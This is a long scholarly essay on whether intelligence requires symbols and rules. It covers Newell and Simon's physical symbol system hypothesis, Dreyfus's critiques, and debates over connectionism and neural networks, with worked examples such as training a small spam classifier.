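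Newell and Simon's own survey in 1976 showed that general intelligence was a long way off. A few programs performed like experts, including Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which worked on chemistry problems. Others played chess or proved theorems like competent amateurs. None came near human level at recognizing scenes, understanding speech or moving about in real space. Newell and Simon thought progress had been limited mainly by a shortage of people and resources, and they had not yet seen any limits to the hypothesis.

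Newell and Simon thought brute force had become a much less promising way to play good chess, though they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. Two decades later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by brute force. Deep Blue ran on symbols and rules, so its victory is some support for the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. But it needed far more search than a grandmaster does, so it is poor evidence that programs will reach human level by searching as selectively as people do.

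### Evidence from people

To support the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system, Newell and Simon studied people, the only generally intelligent systems anyone knew of. They asked people to think aloud while solving problems, wrote programs meant to take the same steps, and compared what the program did with what the person said. Where the two differed, they changed the program. Many of the General Problem Solver's methods came from such transcripts.

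The match was often good. People who solved the DONALD puzzle all filled in the letters in roughly the order given above. But that order comes from the arithmetic, so anything that worked from the most constrained columns would produce much the same sequence, whether or not it contained symbols. Simon and Newell acknowledged that when people adapt well to a task, their behaviour reveals the structure of the task and very little about the mind, which "might be almost anything" within a few measured limits. For example, people seem to work on one thing at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory, and need five or ten seconds to store a new one for good.

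Habits that the task does not require are better evidence. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, go back to the start, and then follow another. A program called MATER kept a list of promising positions and switched between them, which appears to be more efficient. Simon and Newell argued that people don't do this because they can't hold such a list in memory. This is a good argument that human short-term memory is small, but a weaker argument that human thought is symbolic, because a non-symbolic system could also have a small memory.

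The program did not always solve problems the way people did. In logic problems, it kept its simplified planning version of a problem separate from the full version, while people moved freely between the two.

Simon and Newell had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks: chess, logic and letter arithmetic. All three are already expressed in symbols, so we would expect people to manipulate symbols when doing them. We cannot infer from these results what people do when they recognize a face.

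The theory also started from a problem that someone had already put into a workable form. Simon and Newell used a tennis tournament to show how much this matters. The tournament has 109 players, each loser drops out, and the organizers want to pair the players so as to need the fewest matches. Searching all the possible pairings would be hopeless, but no search is needed, because every match eliminates one player and 108 players have to go, so any arrangement takes 108 matches.

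Some critics concluded that the real problem solving is over once a person has found the right way to represent the problem. Simon and Newell replied that people who have solved one letter puzzle know how to represent the next, but still find it hard to solve. This shows that search is part of thinking, but it does not explain how people find the representation. Simon and Newell admitted that their answers to that question were "fragmentary and conjectural". A decade later, Newell (1981) wrote in *The Knowledge Level* that no one had formulated the task of finding a good representation in a way that an AI system could tackle. Dreyfus's objection that people must see what is relevant before they can apply rules also bears on how people find a representation.

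In 1976 Newell and Simon also argued that the hypothesis had no serious competitor. The main alternatives they considered, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were too vague to turn into working programs. That argument no longer holds, because neural networks are specific enough to run as programs.

### More than a universal computer

A physical symbol system is a universal machine, so it can run any computation someone specifies. Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis "goes far beyond" this fact, because it requires an intelligent system to have a particular architecture, that of a symbol system.

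Newell's later writings make it harder to see how physical symbol systems differ from universal computers. Anderson and Perlis (2002) recount in *Symbol Systems* that Newell defined physical symbol systems simply as universal machines in 1980, and in 1981 described them as universal computers "viewed from a different angle". They add that, under the 1976 definition, it is difficult to name any physical thing that could not count as a symbol.

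A laptop running a neural network that recognizes cats is a physical symbol system. Its symbols designate memory addresses and weights, but perhaps none designates whiskers. On a broad reading of the hypothesis, the laptop is evidence for sufficiency because a universal machine is recognizing the cats. On a narrow reading, intelligence has to come from operations on symbols that designate the things the system is thinking about, so the laptop supports the hypothesis only if such symbols have formed inside the trained network.

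The hypothesis specifies an architecture only on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, the sufficiency claim follows from the simulation thesis. The necessity claim is also easily met, at least for people, because anyone with enough paper and patience can follow any Turing machine's table and is in that sense a universal machine. But people who can do this might still think in some quite different way the rest of the time.

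### Which half does superintelligence need?

The necessity half of the hypothesis implies that people are symbol systems, since it holds that every generally intelligent system is one. Newell stated this outright in 1980, in a passage that Port quotes in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*: "humans are instances of physical symbol systems". The sufficiency half has no such implication, since people might achieve by other means what a program achieves with symbols, much as birds and aeroplanes fly differently.

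Someone who hopes to reach superintelligence by writing symbolic programs needs only the sufficiency claim to be true, and a reason to think the programs can go beyond human level. If psychologists proved that people think without symbols, the necessity claim would be false, but this approach could still work. Repeated failures of symbolic programs would be evidence against sufficiency, but people might still be symbol systems of a kind nobody has learned to program.

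Someone who hopes to build superintelligence through brain emulation or machine learning does not need either the necessity or the sufficiency claim to be true in the narrow sense. If the necessity claim were true, a superintelligent neural network would contain symbols, but its builders would not have to put them there or even know about them.

### Nilsson's defence

In 2007 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson defended the hypothesis against its critics. One of their objections concerns symbol grounding, the problem of how a machine's symbols come to refer to things in the world and not only to each other. Nilsson considered this objection a misunderstanding, because the hypothesis already requires a connection to the world.

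The wording supports this, since CUP designates a cup only if the robot can affect the cup or behave in ways that depend on it. But the definition requires this connection without explaining how to make it, and most of the programs that Newell and Simon relied on did not have to make one. A chess program, for example, can play a complete game without sensing a physical board.

Simon defended the hypothesis similarly in a 1993 paper with Alonso Vera. Critics had argued that people and robots often represent things by what those things are doing at the time, as in "the bee that is chasing me". Vera and Simon answered that this is a perfectly good symbol because it denotes any bee doing the chasing. Anderson and Perlis find this convincing for some systems, but not for Genghis, a six-legged robot built by Rodney Brooks.

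The robot Genghis stores two numbers for each leg, one for how far forward it is and one for how high. A simple controller adds up the six forward positions and, if one leg is forward, signals all the legs to move back slightly. A raised leg blocks that signal and swings forward, and another controller lowers it. A timer lifts three of the legs every 2.4 seconds, then the other three, and the robot walks. Genghis never combines symbols into expressions or makes a plan.

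Even if we call the leg positions symbols, they still differ from symbols that denote things and combine into structures, as Anderson and Perlis point out. If every internal state that keeps track of something is a symbol, then anything that reacts to its surroundings has symbols, and the necessity half of the hypothesis is no longer the risky empirical claim that Newell and Simon wanted. Genghis does not refute the necessity half, because it is not generally intelligent, but it does show that something other than a symbol system in the narrow sense can produce useful behaviour.

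Nilsson conceded more to the objection that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, for example to handle the continuously varying signals involved in seeing and moving. Nilsson proposed adding numbers and building hybrid systems. This is sensible engineering, and the sufficiency claim still holds in one sense, because any digital computer can calculate with numbers. But that defence relies on the computer being universal, which is the argument Newell and Simon said they were going beyond. The more a system relies on numerical processing, the weaker the claim that operations on designating symbols are enough.

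Nilsson also replied to critics who deny that the brain is a computer, maintaining that it is computational. This computation thesis is too weak to show that intelligence requires a physical symbol system, because a brain could compute without using symbols for the things it thinks about.

In a hybrid version of the hypothesis, the necessity claim is only that every generally intelligent system uses some symbols somewhere. This is almost certainly true of people, who use symbols to solve the DONALD puzzle, for example, but it is much weaker than the rule thesis that thought consists of operations on symbols. Whether it is true of machines depends partly on whether trained networks develop their own symbolic structure.

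## Dreyfus's case that skill and relevance cannot be written as rules

Newell and Simon's programs started from problems that someone had already stated in symbols. Everyday behaviour is rarely stated that way, and an old objection to thinking machines is that nobody could write down the rules for it. Turing discussed this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "informality of behaviour".

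### Turing on rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing agreed that no one can write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, but he denied that this shows people are not machines. A driver may have the rule "stop at red, go at green", but a faulty light could show both at once. The driver might decide that stopping is safest, and that decision could cause a new difficulty later.

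He reasoned from a distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop at red". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Something that obeys complete laws of behaviour is a machine of some sort, even if it has no complete rules of conduct.

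It is also much harder to show that there are no such laws. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. So an observer who can't find a pattern in someone's behaviour can't conclude that there isn't one.

Dreyfus thought this was a good answer to the objection as Turing had stated it, but that "laws of behaviour" was ambiguous. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) pointed out that the movements of a human body surely obey the laws of physics. But AI researchers wanted programs that dealt with words, faces and chess positions, not programs that calculated those movements, so they needed laws relating what people perceive to what they do. The success of physics is no evidence for such laws, because the same movement of a pen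 can be signing a contract or just writing a name.

### The four assumptions

According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), Dreyfus became interested in AI when students at MIT told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and RAND hired Dreyfus to assess Newell and Simon's work. RAND released his report over their objections.

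In that report, Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the field's optimism to a single "associationist assumption", that thinking consists of "simple determinate operations". By 1972 Dreyfus had divided this into four:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain, usually at the level of neurons, processes information in discrete operations, using "some biological equivalent of on/off switches".
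2. The psychological assumption is that we can view the mind as "a device operating on bits of information according to formal rules".
3. The epistemological assumption is that "all knowledge can be formalized", so that logical relations can express whatever anyone can understand.
4. The ontological assumption is that the world is "a set of facts each logically independent of all the others".

The psychological assumption is very close to the rule thesis. Dreyfus had in mind rules like those Newell and Simon wrote, which are about the subject matter of the problem.

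The biological assumption is a narrow version of the computation thesis. Dreyfus thought the evidence was already against it, because the rate at which a neuron fires seemed to matter more than any single pulse. But the computation thesis could still be true, since a brain might compute without on/off switches. Dreyfus added that the biological assumption would be little help to Newell and Simon even if it were true, because a brain could be a vast network of randomly connected switches and contain no rules about chess.

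The epistemological assumption falls between the rule thesis and the simulation thesis. Dreyfus explained it with a cyclist, who stays upright by winding along a series of curves. Their curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curves need to be only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists don't follow this rule, even unconsciously, but it describes what they manage to do. The epistemological assumption is that all orderly behaviour can be described in some such way, and that a computer can use the description to reproduce it.

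The simulation thesis is weaker than this, because it also allows a program that calculates what the neurons do and contains no rule about bicycles. Dreyfus granted in 1965 that such a program was possible in principle, but he dismissed it in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

The ontological assumption is about the world, so it matches none of the four theses, but the rule thesis and the epistemological assumption both depend on it because formal rules need definite facts to apply to. None of Dreyfus's four assumptions is the performance thesis. He was mainly attacking people's reasons for expecting intelligent machines, and he thought that without those reasons, the disappointing results of the 1960s should make everyone pessimistic.

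### Rules for applying rules

One of Dreyfus's main arguments comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein:

1. Suppose that all orderly behaviour comes from following rules.
2. To follow a rule, a person has to recognize that it covers the present situation.
3. By the supposition, recognizing this takes another rule, which the person also has to apply.
4. So nobody could ever finish applying a rule.
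5. People do act in orderly ways, so not all orderly behaviour comes from following rules.

Dreyfus took his best examples from language. "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors, even though it breaks a rule about which objects fit inside which. A programmer could add a rule for this odd use of "in", but people can break that rule too and still be understood.

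The regress argument works against anyone who thinks that people consult a rule at every step, but not against rules in general, because a machine can stop the regress. When a Turing machine reads "8 above 6", its construction makes it write 4 without consulting a further rule about how to read its table. Dreyfus accepted this. He wrote that a computer responds directly to holes in a punched card or points in a television picture. But he objected that people have no such stopping place. A red spot always triggers feeding in a baby herring gull, whereas he thought nothing in human life has the same significance in every situation. The regress therefore refutes the rule thesis only if his claim about human life is true.

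Turing's distinction is also a problem for Dreyfus here. Nobody has to apply a law of behaviour. A planet orbits without recognizing that it is near the sun, and a neuron fires without recognizing a situation. A computer that calculated what the neurons do would face no regress, and it should be as flexible as the brain. Dreyfus replied that such a computer would process information about chemistry, not the information the person is processing. This seems right, and it protects his case against the rule thesis, but it gives no reason to expect the computer to behave less intelligently.

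He also suggested that the laws of physics might rule out a calculation of that size, citing H. J. Bremermann's estimate that a gram of matter can process at most 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. But in the simple model that Shulman and Bostrom used, each neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, so a brain of 86 billion neurons takes about 10¹⁴. Bremermann's limit would matter only if a simulation had to be vastly more detailed than this model.

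### Which facts matter

The relevance problem is the difficulty of telling which of countless facts matter in a situation without first examining them all. Dreyfus's argument from it runs roughly as follows:

1. In everyday life, any of an indefinite number of facts may turn out to matter.
2. Which ones do matter depends on the situation and on what the person is trying to do.
3. A program that stores facts separately must either check them all, and never finish, or exclude some in advance, and sometimes miss one that matters.
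4. The program could use rules to recognize the situation, but it would first have to pick out the facts that identify the situation, which is the same problem again.
5. So a program of this kind can't cope with everyday life as people do.

Dreyfus gave the example of someone who bets against the favourite in a horse race after reading that its jockey's mother died the day before. A computer might also know that people often perform badly after a death in the family. But the philosopher Charles Taylor pointed out that no one would have filed this fact under "horse racing", because it bears on countless other things.

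The problem is just as serious in a kitchen. Suppose a cook is carrying a pan of boiling pasta to the sink. The toddler behind the cook, the wet patch on the floor and the dishes in the sink all matter, but the colour of the tiles, the day of the week and the name of the pan's maker don't. Then the cook hears on the radio that the maker is recalling its pans because the handles come off. The maker's name now matters, and the cook puts the pan down at once, without thinking about the tiles or the day of the week.

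A program could quickly check 1,000 facts about the kitchen one at a time, but it would find the danger only by combining the name on the pan with the news on the radio. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky guessed that a machine would need about 100,000 "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and these form about 5 billion pairs. A rule like "consider only what could cause a spill" would reduce the number of combinations, but to apply it, the program would first have to know that a manufacturer's name could be relevant to a spill.

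Experience with hand-written knowledge supports Dreyfus. Starting in 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common sense in a formal language. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over several decades, but the system never had the general common sense of an ordinary adult.

The argument is weaker when applied to computers in general. People miss relevant facts all the time, and many cooks wouldn't have been listening to the radio. Dreyfus noted that human bettors aren't omniscient. A program that ignores most facts therefore only needs to guess about as well as people do. Step 3 also assumes that the program examines explicit facts and has no other way to find the right one. In a neural network, many inputs can affect the result at once, and training can strengthen the connections between things that tend to matter together, so the program doesn't have to go through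 a list of pairs.

Dreyfus made a related argument about circularity in 1965. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. People can understand the words because they tolerate some ambiguity, whereas a computer would have to settle every meaning before it could settle any. The same difficulty arises in chess, where whether a piece is in danger depends on things like the threat of a forced mate, which depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He predicted that a program with a sufficiently refined definition of danger would get caught in a loop.

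But circular dependence doesn't always prevent a computer from finding an answer. Suppose x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, so that each number depends on the other. If a computer starts by guessing 0 for both and keeps substituting, it gets 1, then 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the right answer, 2, without having to settle either number first. Chess programs also start with rough estimates of how good a position is and improve them by looking further ahead.

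### Skill, the body and needs

People can do many things that they can't explain, such as recognizing a friend's walk. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Dreyfus drew on Polanyi's account of tools and gave the example of a blind man with a cane. The man notices the cane's weight and hardness when he examines it, but while using it he notices the things it touches rather than the pressure in his palm.

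Tacit knowledge doesn't by itself refute the rule thesis, since people may follow rules they are unaware of. Dreyfus's argument from skill therefore needs more premises:

1. All intelligent behaviour depends on skills such as recognizing patterns and handling things.
2. These skills depend on having a body, which anticipates whole situations and not separate details, and on having needs.
3. Such anticipations and needs are partly indeterminate, but a digital computer can only pass through a series of exactly determined states.
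4. So a digital computer can't have general intelligence.

To illustrate anticipation, Dreyfus described reaching for a glass of water and getting milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither water nor milk, and you can tell whether it is fresh or sour only after you realize it is milk. You have to recognize the whole before the details make sense. His example of a need was falling in love. Before a man falls in love, he doesn't need that particular woman, so she couldn't have been on a list of his goals. Afterwards he does need her, and feels he had been missing her all along.

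Dreyfus would have accepted part of Chalmers's reply that engineers can give an AI a robot body or simulate its surroundings. In 1972 Dreyfus assumed that people could in principle build an embodied artificial agent if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. He denied only that a digital computer could control such an agent. The disagreement is therefore about step 3, the weakest step.

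A system can have exact states at one level and vague features at another. A weather model consists entirely of exact numbers, but the storm in it has no exact edge. Similarly, a program's exact states might together form a vague expectation.

Dreyfus's own account of how skills begin is also easy to implement on a computer. In his account, someone waves a hand about at random, touches something, and finds that this satisfies a need. The person can then repeat the movement without knowing any geometry, on the principle "Do that again". This is close to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries various actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. Programmers usually decide what counts as a reward, while Dreyfus thought people discover what they need. That difference is a stronger reason to doubt that the program would be like a person than to doubt that it could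 become very capable.

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert mocked the suggestion that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer would be too slow for ping-pong. Dreyfus still wrote in 1972 that the outlook was "not very promising", because the computer would have to finish all its calculations before the ball arrived. Papert turned out to be right. Robots were returning the ball by the 1980s, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people of varying skill. The ping-pong dispute was about speed, however, and the relevance problem doesn't depend on it.

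### From novice to expert in five stages

Learners often begin with rules. Dreyfus claimed in 1972 that when they improve, they don't merely go on following the same rules unconsciously, but hand control over to the body. He and Stuart later developed this idea into five stages, which they presented in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A learner driver might go through them like this:

1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can identify, for example by changing gear whenever the speedometer reaches a certain number.
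2. An advanced beginner also uses signs that are hard to define, such as the sound of an engine that is straining.
3. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as getting to the airport quickly, and uses it to decide what to pay attention to.
4. A proficient driver coming to a bend in the rain immediately feels that the car is going too fast, and then has to decide whether to brake.
5. An expert's foot comes off the accelerator without any decision.

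The brothers based the stages mostly on their own experience and on what pilots, drivers, chess players and language learners reported. They also had some evidence that didn't depend on introspection. Air Force instructors taught beginners a fixed order for scanning the instruments, but researchers who recorded the instructors' eye movements found that they didn't follow it. The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at about five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

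This suggests that experts can do well without consciously working through rules. It doesn't show that they follow no rules unconsciously, and Kaplan was only one player. The instructors may have been following more complicated rules than the one they taught, although Dreyfus could fairly reply that nobody had found any. Masters also play better with more time, so deliberate calculation must still help.

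Even if the five stages accurately describe how people learn, a machine might not have to go through them. Deep Blue won at chess by the kind of calculation that human experts are supposed to stop relying on.

### Which predictions held

Dreyfus was right about the near future. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and by 1965 he expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Neither prediction came true in time. Dreyfus recognized in 1965 that stagnation tended to follow early successes in AI, and he compared the field to alchemy, where early success with quicksilver had encouraged centuries of futile attempts to make gold.

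To predict what computers would eventually do, he divided intelligent activities into four areas. The table gives the version of 1972.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Rote learning, word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | He was right |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, simple logic | Computers can do it | He was right |
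| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Computers can do some of it but will soon run into trouble | Computers beat the best players and prove theorems that mathematicians could not |
| Nonformal | Riddles, natural translation, distorted patterns, open-ended problems | No program can do it as an adult does | Hand-written rules did badly, but trained networks do much of it well |

In 1965 Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program, and that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. The loss didn't refute his description of the 1965 programs, but he had also written that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He admitted that in chess this was only a practical obstacle, and faster computers and better programs have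 since removed it.

In 1972 Dreyfus thought further progress towards a machine that could take dictation was unlikely, but phones now do this. He also quoted an example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a child looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work out that the pen was a playpen. Dreyfus thought the example made the problem look too easy. A program might solve it using facts about sizes, but in a spy film the box might really be inside a fountain pen. Language models can usually handle both cases.

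Dreyfus's predictions about hand-written rules were therefore much better than his predictions about digital computers. His arguments had never really supported the latter. In 1972 he noted that a digital computer can simulate a network of neurons without heuristic rules, and he left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn. Those two remarks were a better guide to the future than his claim that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

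### Dreyfus on neural networks

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the renewed popularity of neural networks. They thought symbolic AI was failing because it falsely assumed that every domain, including everyday life, must have a theory. A network can learn from examples without such a theory, so the objection to hand-written rules doesn't apply to it.

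Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a different worry, about how a network generalizes. The series 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the differences are 1, 2 and 3. Both answers fit, and people agree on one only when they share a sense of what is simple or reasonable. A designer can build a network that generalizes only in approved ways, but then much of the intelligence is the designer's, and the network may be unable to adapt to a new context. To share our sense of what is reasonable, a network might need a brain much like ours, along with our needs, our emotions and a humanlike body.

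Dreyfus kept this objection in the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Around that time he liked to illustrate it with a story he called a legend. In the story, the army trained a network to tell photographs of forests with tanks from photographs of forests without them, and it did very well until it was given new ones. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because the two original sets were taken on days with different weather.

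The objection is a good one, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence as such. A machine that generalizes differently from people may do worse on some tasks and better on others, including some where it notices patterns that people miss. It has to generalize as people do only where the right answer is whatever people would find sensible, as in judging a joke or carrying out a vague request. "Nearly all cognitive tasks" includes many tasks of this kind. Still, a network without a body might learn from people's writing what they find sensible, and today's language models seem to have largely done so.

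### Is relevance beyond any algorithm?

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues gave the relevance problem a much wider scope. They argued that no algorithm can fully capture how a living thing judges what is relevant, whether the algorithm consists of hand-written rules or of a trained network. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An algorithm can work only on a well-defined problem, stated in terms that someone has fixed beforehand.
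2. Living things face ill-defined problems, and have to turn them into well-defined ones by picking out what is relevant.
3. An algorithm for picking out what is relevant would itself need a well-defined problem, and so on without end.
4. So living things don't judge relevance by means of an algorithm, and cognition is not computation.

They attribute the ability to the way organisms continually build and maintain themselves. Things matter to an organism because it has to stay alive, and they think this is true even of bacteria.

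The argument depends on what its first premise means. It could mean that an algorithm needs a fixed form of input, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. That is true, but then the regress stops at the form of the input. The premise could also mean that someone must have fixed which categories matter, which doesn't follow from the first reading and seems false. Bostrom's sonar network received its signals in a fixed form, but nobody had specified what distinguishes a mine from a submarine.

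Organisms don't start from nothing either. The bacterium *E. coli* inherits receptors for certain chemicals, so evolution settled what would be relevant to it before it was born. As it swims, it in effect compares the current concentration of a food with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it is less likely to change direction if the concentration has risen. If inherited receptors can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why sensors and an initial program couldn't stop it for a machine.

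Jaeger and colleagues could answer that organisms also change over time, and may use their bodies and surroundings in ways that nobody could have listed in advance. This does set them apart from most machines. But an algorithm doesn't need a list of everything it might come to represent, just as people can spell new words with the same 26 letters.

If they are right in spite of this, the computation thesis is false, and therefore so is the rule thesis. The simulation thesis could still be true. They claim that algorithms can't capture relevance completely, but a simulation only has to be close enough to behave as intelligently as a person, and people's own judgements of relevance are far from perfect.

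## Neural networks and whether they work by rules

Bostrom's sonar network learned its categories from examples, and a far smaller network is enough to show how a program can do that.

### How training sets the weights

Suppose a mail program uses a neural network to recognize spam from two clues: whether a message contains the word "free" and whether it contains "meeting". Each clue is an input that equals 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get its output. If the output is above 0.5, the message counts as spam. Both weights start at 0.

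Someone has labelled two messages for training. "Free watches" is spam, so its output should be 1. "Are you free for a meeting?" is ordinary mail, so its output should be 0. After each message, the program subtracts its actual output from the correct output and adds half of this error to the weight of every clue word in the message.

| Message | Output | Error | New weight of "free" | New weight of "meeting" |
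|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free watches | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Are you free for a meeting? | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Free watches | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| Are you free for a meeting? | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.4375 | −0.4375 |

After twenty rounds the weights are about 0.997 and −0.997, and both outputs are almost exactly right. The network now counts "free" as evidence of spam, and "meeting" cancels that evidence, though nobody wrote either rule. It also classifies a message containing only "meeting" as ordinary mail, though no such message was in the training examples.

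Larger networks have "hidden" units between the inputs and the output. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky 1988) explained that nobody specifies what value a hidden unit should have, even during training. The program works out how much each weight contributed to the error and changes all of them slightly. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and it learns them mostly by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text. A single weight in a language model usually has no meaning that anyone can identify, unlike the weights in the spam network, which each have an obvious purpose.

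### Exact steps about numbers

A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of the spam network's training without knowing what spam is. The same is true of the largest language model, if the clerk also has a table of random numbers for the programs that use them. As in the sonar network, the exact rules are about numbers, not the task. Smolensky pointed out that when a network runs on an ordinary computer, the symbols in the program stand for the activity of units and the strength of connections, not for the things people think about when they do the task. He called it a "nonissue" whether mental programs run on networks or conventional computers, since each can simulate the other. The important question is whether anyone can give a complete and exact account of thinking in terms of the concepts that people consciously use. The rule thesis, unlike the computation thesis, implies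 that someone could.

People still write some rules for a network. They choose its size, the formula for changing the weights and the examples it learns from, and they may give a trained language model pages of instructions in English. But the network gets most of its knowledge of the task from training.

### The systematicity argument

The best-known argument that minds are not networks of this kind comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). "Connectionism" is the view that minds are such networks. The argument runs:

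1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Thought is "systematic" in this way, and that is no accident.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do. Thoughts therefore have something like a grammar, and there is a "language of thought".
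4. Connectionist networks don't store or operate on structures of this kind.
5. So, at the level where its states represent things, the mind is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two ways of knowing a language. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't either. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, you should be able to teach it to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

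A network could have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such units would be no more closely related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle". Nothing would then explain why everyone who has one of the first two units also has the other.

They did allow that, at a lower level, the brain might be a network that implements a symbol system, much as a laptop's circuits implement a spreadsheet. In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin puts the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism is not an adequate theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

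The third step is the most doubtful. Symbols don't guarantee systematicity, because a symbol system's grammar could allow "Ann introduced Bill" and forbid "Bill introduced Ann". Defenders of the argument reply that this would take an extra, unmotivated rule, so symbol systems are at least systematic by default. The reply is fair, but it turns the argument into a comparison between two explanations, so a better theory of networks could change the result.

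Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is also about how people think. They never denied that a network could behave systematically, so even if they are right, their argument doesn't rule out a superintelligent network.

### Smolensky's alternative

Smolensky thought people have two kinds of processing. When a physics student works through a problem with formulas from a textbook, a "conscious rule interpreter" carries out instructions one by one. Cultures put knowledge into rules so that different people, including beginners, can use it and get the same results. But the student's professor may see the answer at once. Smolensky attributed this to an "intuitive processor", which also handles perception, fluent speech and practically every other skill.

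Psychologists and AI researchers had usually assumed that the professor is following the same sort of rules as the student, only unconsciously. Smolensky rejected this, partly because programs built on the assumption were brittle and because nobody had managed to write down common sense. On his alternative:

- The state of the intuitive processor is a long list of numbers, one for each unit, and its knowledge lies in the connections.
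- A concept such as "coffee" is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- A complete and exact description is possible only at the level of the units. Any description in terms of concepts leaves something out or is only approximately true.

Smolensky's account is close to the Dreyfus brothers' account of how a novice becomes an expert, but it adds a mechanism. If he is right, the rule thesis correctly describes how a student thinks when working from a textbook, but not most other thinking.

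In the later paper *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor*, Smolensky pointed out that Turing's theory describes procedures for the conscious rule interpreter, and suggested that intuition may need a different theory of computation. In 1988 he had thought that networks with continuously varying values might compute things that no Turing machine can. Today's networks run on digital computers, so their achievements do not depend on that possibility.

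Smolensky wrote in 1988 that it was "far from clear" whether neural networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. That doubt no longer seems reasonable. The remaining disagreement is about whether networks do these tasks systematically, and how.

### Do networks now behave as if they had symbols?

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) considers three abilities that researchers have long taken as evidence of symbols in the mind. It concludes that neural networks now have all three to a comparable degree, when judged by the standards researchers apply to people.

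Compositionality is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and a language model has written a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. These successes are anecdotes, and there are also failures. Image generators sometimes give a colour to the wrong object, and a misspelling or a change of tone can make a language model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise have refused. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with their knowledge of the world.

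Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model that is weak by current standards, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. This is better evidence than the anecdotes because the researchers could search the training data. It shows that the model wasn't just repeating stored sentences, though producing a new sentence structure is far from unlimited productivity.

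The evidence on fast learning is more mixed. People learn a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, while a language model typically learns from trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Networks that learn from scratch on a child's share of words do much worse. But a trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples. A small network can also learn a new artificial language from little data if it first practises on many short learning problems, a method called meta-learning. So networks can learn fast, but only after a great deal of slow learning. Evolution may have given people some of what networks have to learn slowly.

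Griffiths and colleagues argue that people's behaviour alone does not show that people think with symbols, since networks without any built-in symbols behave in much the same way. They did not conclude that symbols are irrelevant. Grammar and logic may correctly describe the problem that a mind has to solve, even if the mind solves it by some other process that approximates them. They also noted that all the networks they considered had learned from language, computer code or mathematics, which are themselves symbolic, so the networks' behaviour might depend on symbols in the data.

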